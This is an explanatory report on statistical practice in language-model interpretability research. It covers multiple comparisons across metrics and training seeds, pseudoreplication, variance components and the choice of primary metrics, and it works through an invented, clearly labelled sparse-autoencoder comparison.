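# Multiple comparisons across metrics and random seeds in interpretability studies, and which summary statistics to report

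## Runs, seeds, metrics and the growth of false positives

Interpretability research studies the inside of trained neural networks, mostly language models, to explain how they arrive at their outputs. In much of this work, researchers now fit an analytical tool to a network's internal activity, score the result on several metrics, repeat the fitting with different random seeds, and test the differences. Any single test can come out positive by chance, and a study that runs many tests will probably produce at least one false positive. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The problem arises quickly in interpretability studies because every extra metric or repetition adds differences to test.

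### What an interpretability study measures

Each layer of a language model computes activations, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from those activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. High accuracy means that the activations carry this information, but the model may not use it, so *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats probing as a correlational method. To find out whether a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they replace the component's activation with its value on a different input and record how the output changes.

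Researchers also usually use patching to find a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. The behaviours studied in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) include predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. The paper describes the search for a circuit as a chain of estimates. For each connection in the network, the researcher patches in the value from a corrupted version of the prompt and measures the effect on the output, or approximates it with a faster method. The researcher then averages each connection's effect over a set of prompts and keeps the connections that matter most. Méloux and colleagues score the resulting circuit by its circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone and the full model give different answers.

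Sparse autoencoders, the subject of the worked example below, address the problem that a single activation value usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading the values one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. In the basic form described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, while a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of h pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of h is one feature, also called a latent.

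Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so there is no answer key against which to mark a sparse autoencoder. Researchers fall back on indirect metrics. SAEBench, the benchmark suite that Karvonen and colleagues built, contains eight, and versions of four of them will recur throughout:

- Probing accuracy. For a known concept, researchers pick the few latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, train a probe on those latents alone, and record its accuracy.
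- Loss recovered. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. The score is (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss after setting the activations to zero. If those losses were 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0, the score would be 6.65/7.0, or 95 on a scale of 100.
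- Disentanglement. Researchers edit latents to change one fact and check that related facts survive. An edit might make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, for instance, while it still gives French as the language of Parisians. The score averages the success of the edit and the absence of side effects.
- Automated-description score. A language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will do so. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

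These metrics can disagree. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka autoencoder did slightly worse than competing designs on the older reconstruction metrics but much better on disentanglement. This is a good reason to report several metrics, but comparing two methods on four or eight metrics means running four or eight tests instead of one.

### What a training seed and an evaluation seed change

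In this report, a run is one complete training of a model, probe or sparse autoencoder, with everything measured on it. Two runs of the same method on the same data will differ because the weights start at random values and the data arrive in random order. The training seed is the number that fixes these choices. An evaluation seed fixes the random choices made when measuring a finished run, such as which prompts to sample. Reusing a seed of either kind does not guarantee an identical result. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that a seed fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers a program uses, but graphics processors may still add numbers in a varying order.

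Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed can change which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the seed for the initial weights. In one autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model, also varying only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The two percentages come from different models, dictionary sizes and measures of sharing, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which is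 typical. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that rarely reappear contribute little to reconstruction, so two runs can have noticeably different features but similar scores for loss recovered.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much the evaluation seed alone changes a score by evaluating one trained autoencoder five times. Probing accuracy with five latents averaged 0.852 and typically varied by 0.003 between repetitions. Another SAEBench metric, targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, averaged 0.094 and varied by 0.021, almost a quarter of its average. In a separate experiment, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three training seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant ranked first with each seed.

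Measurement noise alone can change results substantially. Méloux and colleagues studied trained language models without retraining them. They drew 100 new data sets with replacement from their original prompts and searched for the circuit again on each one. The resulting circuits varied widely. Small changes in the average effects can move a connection across the threshold for inclusion, which changes the shape of the circuit.

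Some studies use a single seed for both training and measurement. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning (2024)*, one seed controls the autoencoder's initial weights and the data samples for training and evaluation. The study compares two seeds and reports robust results. If the results had differed, the comparison could not have shown whether training or measurement caused the difference.

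### An invented data set

The numbers in this example are fictitious. No laboratory trained these runs, and the methods have no names beyond A and B.

Suppose a team wants to know whether method B trains better sparse autoencoders than method A. It picks eight training seeds and trains one autoencoder with each method on each seed, for sixteen runs in all. The two runs with the same seed share their initial weights and data order. The team scores every run on the four metrics above, each on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. For each seed and metric, it subtracts A's score from B's, so a positive difference favours B.

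| B − A, in points | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Seed 6 | Seed 7 | Seed 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Loss recovered | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Disentanglement | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Automated-description score | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

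Each of the 32 entries is a contrast, the difference between two conditions on one metric. Each has some measurement noise because the team scored the runs on a finite sample of prompts. In this example, that noise has a standard error of 0.2 points, so scoring the same two autoencoders on fresh prompts would typically shift the difference between them by about that much.

B's mean advantage is 1.0 point on both probing accuracy and loss recovered, but only the probing advantage holds with every seed. On loss recovered, B wins by 2.5 points with seed 5 and loses by half a point with seed 2, so a test confined to one seed's prompts could favour either method.

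### Standard error, p-value and 95% interval

The usual test for paired data is the paired t-test, which uses only the eight differences, not the sixteen original scores. Pairing helps because subtraction removes any effect a seed has equally on both methods. Loss recovered is a good example because its result is neither clearly significant nor clearly insignificant.

The mean difference is 1.0 points, and the eight differences deviate from it by 1.0, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.6. The squared deviations sum to 8.44. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of seeds, gives a variance of 1.21, whose square root is the standard deviation, 1.10 points. The standard deviation describes how far the differences for individual seeds spread around their mean.

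The standard error of the mean describes something else, namely how precisely eight seeds pin down the average that the team would obtain from a very large number of seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so here it is 1.10/√8 = 0.39. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, draws the same line between dispersion and precision. More seeds would shrink the standard error. They would not shrink the standard deviation, which reflects how erratic the training itself is. (The 0.2 points mentioned earlier is a standard error too, but for a single pair of runs under repeated sampling of prompts.)

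The test statistic t, the mean divided by its standard error, is 2.58 when calculated without intermediate rounding. The p-value is 0.037 under Student's t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, which accounts for estimating the spread from only eight observations.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the hypothesis under test. Here that hypothesis, called the null, is that A and B do not differ on average across training seeds. The other assumptions are that the eight differences are independent and come from a roughly normal distribution. If all of these assumptions held, about 3.7% of studies like this one would produce a t at least 2.58 from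 zero in either direction. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is true.

Greenland and colleagues add an assumption that researchers often forget, that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A team that runs four tests and reports only the one with the smallest p-value violates this assumption, even if it calculated each p-value correctly.

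The same quantities give a 95% confidence interval. With 7 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.365, so the interval is 1.0 ± 2.365 × 0.39, or 0.08 to 1.92 points. If many teams repeated the study and its assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean difference, but any single interval either contains it or does not. The interval also contains all the values that the t-test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Zero lies just outside it, so p is just below 0.05. Intervals are more informative than p-values alone because they show the size of the effect and how uncertain it is, but they can still be misinterpreted. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, finds that a high proportion of respondents still overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

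The same calculation for the other metrics gives the following raw p-values, which are not corrected for the number of tests the team ran.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | t | Raw p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 6.51 | 0.0003 |
| Loss recovered | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 2.58 | 0.037 |
| Disentanglement | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
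| Automated-description score | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 3.18 | 0.015 |

By the customary standard, which calls a result significant when p is below 0.05, B beats A on three metrics out of four.

### How false positives accumulate

A threshold of 0.05 means accepting a 5% chance of a false positive on each test where the null hypothesis is true. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, uses coins to explain how the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and declares it unfair if it lands heads nine or more times. A fair coin fails this check about 1% of the time. With five fair coins, the chance that at least one fails is about 5%.

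If a null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If m null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the probability that none of the m tests produces a false positive is 0.95^m, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m. This probability is the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests over which a researcher wants to control errors together. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the rate as 18.55% for four tests and 40.13% for ten.

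In the invented study, m depends on what the team decides to test. It could average over seeds and run one test per metric, as in the table above. It could test each entry of the data table separately, using only the prompts from that entry's seed. Or it could compare each pair of seeds on every metric. Eight seeds form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, which gives 112 tests across four metrics.

| What the team tests | Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive, if all nulls are true and the tests independent | Expected number of false positives |
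|---|---|---|---|
| The mean over seeds, on each metric | 4 | 19% | 0.2 |
| Each seed separately, on each metric | 32 | 81% | 1.6 |
| Each pair of seeds, on each metric | 112 | over 99% | 5.6 |

The percentages in the third column assume that the tests are independent, which they are not in such a study. The dependence is clearest for the pairs of seeds. The difference between seeds 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between seeds 1 and 2 and between seeds 2 and 3. Seven differences therefore determine all 28, and the true chance of a false positive among the 112 tests is lower than the formula gives. The metrics are not independent either, because the team measures all four on the same runs. In the invented data, the seeds that favour B on loss recovered also tend to favour it on the description score, with a correlation of 0.89.

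*Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) gives simple limits on how much dependence between tests can matter. With m true null hypotheses, each tested at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is between 0.05 and m × 0.05. The lower limit applies when the tests always err together, and the upper limit when no two err at once. For four tests, the range is 5% to 20%. Independence gives 18.55%, slightly below the maximum, although EGAP calls it the worst case. The last column of the table needs no adjustment for dependence, because the expected number of false positives is always m × 0.05. Correlation changes how the false positives are distributed, so that many studies have none and a few have several.

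In the best-known demonstration, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested each of the thousands of small volumes in the brain scans without correcting for the number of tests, and some results were significant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. The experiment fed the network 300 sentences from film reviews, reduced each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, and tested every direction in every layer for correlation with the sentiment of the sentence. Some of these tests were significant at 0.05 without a correction, though according to the paper such weak correlations would probably not survive one. The paper treats this as the easy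 case. A probe trained on the same random network also reached a nontrivial accuracy, and correcting for the number of tests can't make that accuracy evidence of a learned mechanism. Researchers need to compare the trained network with a random one to get such evidence.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's rule, which tests each of the m hypotheses at the significance level 0.05/m. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 0.05, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

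## Single runs as description, seed averages as evidence

Bonferroni's rule limits the errors in the tests a team runs, but it does not show whether those tests are relevant to the team's claim. In the invented study, the four tests of seed-level means and the 32 tests of individual seeds address different questions. Before applying any correction, the team therefore has to name the population its claim is about, and then the unit of replication, which is what it must repeat independently to learn about that population.

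### Choosing the population and the unit

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which draws general conclusions from a sample. A map of the circuit in one trained copy of GPT-2 is idiographic. Trott argues that interpretability researchers mostly want to make general claims but often have evidence from only a single case. According to the position paper *Position* (2026), most circuit analysis covers one model, often at one checkpoint (a copy saved during training). Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether retraining the model with another seed would produce the same circuit.

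Fixing every source of randomness lets other people reproduce a number exactly. But Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) point out in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that it also restricts the conclusion to one training configuration on one test set.

| Claim | Population | What the team must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| These two trained autoencoders differ | Prompts like the ones in the test | Prompts |
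| Method B tends to beat method A on this language model and data | Runs from other training seeds | Training seeds |
| Removing random components from this model does little | Random selections of components | Selections |
| Method B tends to beat method A on language models generally | Language models | Language models, with several seeds for each |

The third row applies to any study that uses a random control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. For comparison, the paper also removes randomly selected heads. In Pythia 1B, a small open language model, removing the first random selection raised the measured rate from a baseline of 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further selections averaged 8.02%, and none exceeded 28.30%. In another model, OLMo 1B, the first selection was typical.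 Retraining Pythia would not have exposed the problem, because the outlier came from the choice of heads.

Running more seeds does not show whether a result holds on other data sets or architectures. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, compared a learned method for repairing damaged image classifiers with a direct search. Over 35 seeds on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing pictures, the learned method gained 0.547 percentage points of accuracy. Over 82 new seeds on the CIFAR-10 data set, with a different network architecture, the gain was 0.033 points, with a 95% interval from −0.314 to 0.371. More seeds on Fashion-MNIST would have made the first estimate more precise, but they could not have been used to predict the second.

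### What the 32 per-seed tests show

Suppose the team in the invented study tests each seed separately. It divides each difference by the standard error of 0.2 points and calls the result significant if the ratio is beyond 1.96 in either direction. Any difference of 0.4 points or more passes, and 26 of the 32 differences do.

With Bonferroni's rule, the threshold for each test becomes 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The ratio has to reach about 3.16, which requires a difference of 0.63 points, and sixteen results remain significant.

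| Metric | Significant at 0.05: for B / for A | After Bonferroni: for B / for A | Seed-level mean | Raw p-value for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 8 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.0003 |
| Loss recovered | 6 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.037 |
| Disentanglement | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Automated-description score | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.015 |

In the disentanglement row, six of the eight tests are significant, three for each method, while the average difference is close to zero. After the correction, B is still ahead by 0.9 points on seed 7, and A is still ahead by 0.8 on seed 2. Neither result is likely to be a false positive, because the correction removes results that chance in the sampling of prompts could explain. B's autoencoder seems to be better than A's on seed 7 and worse on seed 2. But these are differences between individual autoencoders, and it would be a mistake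 to read either one as evidence about the methods.

Using more prompts would make the problem worse. If the team scored every run on four times as many prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.1, and 31 of the 32 tests would be significant with the same observed differences. Two separately trained networks almost never have exactly equal scores, so a test with enough prompts will nearly always find a significant difference between them.

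Two runs of the same method can differ significantly when only the seed changes, and nobody would conclude from that difference that the method is better than itself. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared two such runs late in a project on fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes and had built five more sets of training data in response. When they retrained one configuration with a different seed, its score on a 1,000-item test moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. The sampling error for a test of that size is about ±3.4 points. They estimated the variation from training at roughly twice that, so an error bar based only on the test items would have left out the larger source of uncertainty.

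### Pseudoreplication

Pooling the prompts from all eight seeds gives one verdict per metric, but it ignores how much the results vary from seed to seed. For loss recovered, the pooled mean is still 1.0 point. If every prompt counts as an independent observation, the standard error is 0.2/√8 = 0.07, and the mean lies about 14 standard errors from zero. The t-test on the eight seed-level differences gave t = 2.58. Probing accuracy also comes out at 14 when pooled, so the pooled calculation doesn't distinguish the two metrics, even though B won on probing with every seed and lost on loss recovered with two.

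Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated observations of one experimental unit as independent units. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named it in 1984. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and reports n = 1,000,000. The packets share one network layout and one seed, so they are a million observations of one experimental unit. The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number and calculate the statistics across runs.

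Several recent studies treat the seed as the unit of analysis. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), the researchers trained eight new adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour), one per training seed, and evaluated each on 80 cases under three evaluation seeds. That makes 1,920 evaluations but only eight units of analysis. A companion comparison of two ways to select training examples also uses eight seeds, so its sign-flip test has eight observations. Tomaszewski also treats the seed as the unit, although some experiments involve 80 separate interventions on each network.

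### Where the variance comes from

The cost of pseudoreplication depends on how much of the variation belongs to seeds and how much to prompts. Suppose a team compares B with A on S training seeds and P prompts and repeats each measurement R times. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a formula for the variance of an average over such a design. With prompts in place of that study's test environments, it reads:

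Var(mean) = σ²_seed/S + σ²_prompt/P + σ²_seed×prompt/(S·P) + σ²_residual/(S·P·R)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. For a difference between two methods, the four components have these meanings:

- σ²_seed: B's average advantage changes from one training seed to another.
- σ²_prompt: some prompts favour B more than others do, whatever the seed.
- σ²_seed×prompt: the prompts that favour B are partly different for each seed.
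- σ²_residual: the same two runs give a different result on the same prompt when the team measures them again, for instance because a model samples its answers at random.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that got 35 of 1,000 test items wrong in a competition. Retrained versions of the model shared 18 of those errors, so those items are hard whatever the seed (a prompt effect). A different seed could correct the other 17 (a seed-by-prompt effect).

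The seed component shrinks only when S, the number of seeds, increases. Once a team has scored each run on a reasonable number of prompts, adding more prompts does little to strengthen a claim about training. On loss recovered, the variance of the eight differences is 1.21, and measurement noise accounts for at most 0.2² = 0.04 of it. Perfect measurement would lower the standard error only from 0.39 to 0.38, while eight more seeds with a similar spread would lower it to 0.27.

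Extra seeds, however, do not reduce the prompt component. If all sixteen runs use the same prompts and those prompts happen to favour B, all eight differences shift upwards together, so the spread among them does not reflect the shift. A t-test on seed-level means therefore supports a claim about new training seeds on that set of prompts. A claim that also covers new prompts has to account for the prompt component, which a team can do by resampling seeds and prompts together.

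### The design effect

A simplified version of the formula shows how far pooling can mislead. Leave out the shared prompt component and give each of S seeds N prompts. Let σ² be the total variance of the difference on a single prompt, and let ρ be the share of σ² that comes from the seed. This share is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two prompts scored with the same seed. The correct variance of the pooled mean is

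ρσ²/S + (1 − ρ)σ²/(S·N) = [σ²/(S·N)] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance a team gets by treating all S·N prompts as independent. The second, the design effect, is the factor by which that variance is too small. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, so the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of √20.98, or about 4.6.

A correlation of 0.02 would be invisible on a scatter plot of individual prompts, but it matters because it applies to every pair of prompts within a seed. The thousand prompts provide only as much information about the training method as 48 independent prompts would. Even with unlimited prompts, the equivalent number of independent prompts could not exceed 1/ρ, which is 50.

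The invented study is slightly worse. If the standard error of 0.2 came from 1,000 prompts, the variance within a seed would be 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 per prompt, and the variance between seeds is about 1.17. That gives ρ = 0.028 and a standard error that is too small by a factor of 5.4. Dividing the pooled result of 14 by this factor gives 2.6, nearly the value from the t-test on seed-level means.

### A study that measured the components

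Reveron-Fonseca estimated these components for small agents that search a grid for a red ball. The same 30 seeds were used to train agents with memory (an LSTM network) and agents without it (an MLP network), for 60 runs in total. Reveron-Fonseca tested each trained agent on 64 maps, then repeated the test three times with newly sampled actions. The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and those without on 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The agent with memory had the higher success rate for 29 seeds and tied for the other.

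A single test run was fairly reliable for this success rate. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the agents with memory, 37% for those without, and 25% for the gap between them. The rest came from real differences between trained agents, so more seeds would help, but more replays wouldn't do much.

The same runs gave very different results when the study used a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate was at least 75% at two consecutive checks during training. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in this verdict. Replaying the saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 with memory, since an agent near the threshold can land on either side of it by luck. The study estimates that a team would need 11 paired seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap in success rate, and 93 for the same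 chance of detecting a 10-point gap in the share of seeds that pass. These numbers come from one task and one training algorithm, so other studies need their own estimates.

Variation between maps was the largest source of uncertainty once the claim extended beyond the 64 maps in the test. For the agents without memory, this variation alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±7.4 points, which training more seeds would not reduce. Reveron-Fonseca accordingly treats the training seed as the unit in the main comparisons and states that maps are not replicates.

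Replicating the study's result over 30 seeds established that the gap was real, but not that memory caused it. In a follow-up with 20 new seeds, Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size one extra input, the number of steps taken so far. This network came within 3.3 points of the one with memory, so most of the original advantage had come from tracking the number of steps.

### Retraining an interpretability result

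Few interpretability studies repeat the whole process from training to explanation. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, did so for a language model fine-tuned to read simulated logs of office computer use and flag days when a worker may be misusing access. To explain a flag, an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active on days of misuse. The auditor then removes those features and compares the effect with that of a control edit, which leaves the features in place but should otherwise resemble the removal as closely as possible.

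The result depends on how the auditor measures resemblance. For a detector trained with seed 42, a test on a second sample of users supported the claim that a small change in this measure typically erases the difference between the removal and the control. Angdembay then examined three more detectors, trained with seeds 43, 44 and 45, using the same 600 days of activity for each and rules fixed in advance. Each detector had its own sparse autoencoder and its own selection of five features.

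| Training seed | Days on which the comparison was possible, out of 600 | Days with a large enough effect, under two measures of resemblance (at least 10 needed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 67 | 4 and 3 | Uninformative |
| 44 | 73 | 13 and 11 | Replicated |
| 45 | 64 | 8 and 9 | Uninformative |

Seeds 43 and 45 had too few usable days to confirm or contradict the finding, so one replication in three does not mean that the other two failed. With seed 42, the comparison was possible on 196 days, almost three times as many as with any of the new seeds, so the first detector was unusually easy to study. Part of this difference may be due to hardware, since seeds 44 and 45 ran on a different type of graphics processor.

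Analyzing the first detector alone could not have revealed this. Angdembay's confidence intervals come from resampling users while holding the trained model and its features fixed, and the paper states that they do not cover uncertainty from training. Such an interval can be narrow and correct for one detector without providing any information about another.

### Mixed-effects models

Averaging within each seed discards the individual prompts. A linear mixed-effects model keeps them and estimates the components of variance together with the effect of the method. For the invented study, the difference on prompt p with seed s could be

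d_sp = δ + a_s + b_p + e_sp

where δ is B's average advantage, a_s is the deviation of seed s, b_p is the deviation of prompt p, and e_sp is everything else. The advantage δ is a fixed effect, one unknown number. The deviations a_s and b_p are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions centred on zero. The seeds and prompts in the study thus stand in for a larger population of each.

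To test for a difference between methods, Hagmann and colleagues fit two versions of such a model, one that forces the methods to have equal means and one that does not. They then use a likelihood-ratio test to compare how probable the data are under each version. They also show how to add a property of the test items, such as the readability of a sentence, and estimate whether one method's advantage depends on it, which can't be done with an average per seed. The models can also be fitted when some measurements are missing, whereas the gaps would unbalance a simple average.

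A mixed-effects model prevents pseudoreplication only if it includes the right random effects. The basic model in Hagmann and colleagues' explanation has a random effect for the sentence but none for the training run. The sentence effect pairs the two systems' scores on each sentence, which reduces noise, but the model has no term for a shift that affects all the scores of one run. For a claim about training seeds, an analyst has to add a term such as a_s, or the analysis repeats the pooling error.

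Another problem is that a few seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread of a_s. If the deviations are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate with eight seeds, and from about 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. The usual likelihood-ratio test does not account for this uncertainty, because its p-value relies on a large-sample approximation. For loss recovered, it would give p = 0.021, compared with 0.037 from the t-test. If there were no true difference between the methods, a likelihood-ratio test at the 0.05 level would produce a false positive about 8% of the time with eight seeds and about 15% with three.

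In a balanced study like the invented one, where every seed has the same number of prompts and the question concerns only the average, a mixed-effects model with small-sample adjustments is equivalent to a paired t-test on seed-level means. The model is worth the extra work when the design is unbalanced or when the team wants to know which prompts drive the difference. Even then, it cannot add information about training beyond what the seeds contain.

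### When one run is the right evidence

Many questions in interpretability are about one particular model. If an auditor wants to know whether removing a feature changes the answers of a model a company has released, that model is the only one that matters. Prompts are then the right unit of analysis, and a single run can support a valid p-value and interval. Angdembay applies this reasoning to openly released language models. The main analyses use documents as the unit, and the finding replicated in thirteen of fourteen primary runs.

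The per-seed tests have a legitimate use for the same reason. If the invented team plans to publish B's autoencoder from seed 7, its users will want to know that it beats A's on disentanglement by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.3. The average over seeds, 0.05, does not describe the autoencoder they will download. If the team chose seed 7 because of this score, it should not report the same score, since the best of eight noisy results tends to look better than it is. Scoring the chosen autoencoder on fresh prompts avoids the problem.

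Pseudoreplication can still occur within one model. Several prompts may come from the same template, or several days of activity from the same user. For the main estimates, Angdembay averages each user's days and then averages across users, because users with many days would otherwise count more than users with few.

One run can also show that something is possible. Finding a given circuit in a single trained network refutes the claim that such networks never contain it, but gives almost no information about how common the circuit is.

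Some properties vary so little between seeds that one run predicts the others well. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training seeds for each size. In nearly all of these models, such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Their position in the network was less consistent. A researcher with only one seed could not have known that the timing would generalise better than the location.

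The description of a single run also has to specify the hardware, not just the seed. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of interventions on language models, repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor. Several scores changed by up to 0.21 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study therefore reports averages over many configurations rather than individual results.

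The best reason to look at individual runs, even when the claim is about a method, is that an average can hide how they differ. In the Greek fine-tuning experiment, the three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and none was close to their mean of 73.8. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that training occasionally fails, and other measurements from the same runs support this. The low-scoring model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and scored about 20 points lower on logic problems. All three models still reasoned in Greek almost always, so the failure did not affect every outcome of interest. Their estimate that roughly one run in three fails is much less certain, because one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

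The invented data contain a similar pattern. On loss recovered, seeds 1, 3, 5 and 7 favour B by 1.5 to 2.5 points, while seeds 2, 4, 6 and 8 give differences between −0.5 and 0.5. No seed has a difference near the mean of 1.0. Eight values can fall into two groups by chance, but if the groups are real, method B helps a lot in some runs and hardly at all in others. The mean is still the right summary for someone who will train once with a new seed and use the result. A team that can train several autoencoders and keep the best one would care more about how often the large gain occurs, and a researcher would want to know what separates the two groups.

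## Choosing the metrics and listing the tests that count together

With the training seed as the unit of replication, the invented team has four tests left, one per metric. The raw p-values are 0.0003 for probing accuracy, 0.015 for the automated-description score, 0.037 for loss recovered and 0.83 for disentanglement. Whether these results support the claim that B is the better method depends on which metric the claim rests on and which tests belong together in a family. The team should have decided both before seeing the p-values.

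### Primary and secondary metrics

A study's main claim depends on the result for its primary metric. Secondary metrics add context, such as whether an improvement made something else worse, but they cannot make up for a failure on the primary metric. B would have passed easily if the invented team had named probing accuracy as its only primary metric, and failed if it had named disentanglement. B would also have passed with loss recovered as the only primary metric, but not with loss recovered as one of two, because Bonferroni's rule then requires a p-value below 0.025. The team could find a reason for any of these choices after seeing the results, so it has to record its choice beforehand.

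The claim a study makes should determine its metric. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a released autoencoder, so that each latent still activated on the same texts but wrote the wrong direction back into the model's activations. Probing accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the description score stayed at 0.790, because neither metric uses the decoder. The disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing accuracy is therefore a reasonable primary metric for a team that wants to detect concepts, but a team that wants to edit a model's knowledge needs a metric closer to the disentanglement score.

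A plan needs to specify each metric's settings as well as its name. For example, targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one concept, then compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for related concepts. SAEBench reports this metric at seven settings, from 2 latents removed to 500. When Chanin tracked four autoencoders through training, the score rose for all four at settings of 10 latents or fewer and fell for all four at settings of 50 or more. A team that didn't fix the setting in advance could conclude that training helps or that it hurts, depending on which setting it picked.

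The plan also has to specify how the team will summarise its runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with randomly assigned rewards to see how far a model can improve when the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. One partly trained model started at 13.5% on arithmetic problems. In one set of 16 runs, the best run finished at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The paper's formal definition of what a model can reach averages over the randomness of training, while several of its headline figures give the best run. Both summaries are legitimate, but they measure different things, and the best of 16 runs will tend to beat the best of four even if the model and training method are the same.

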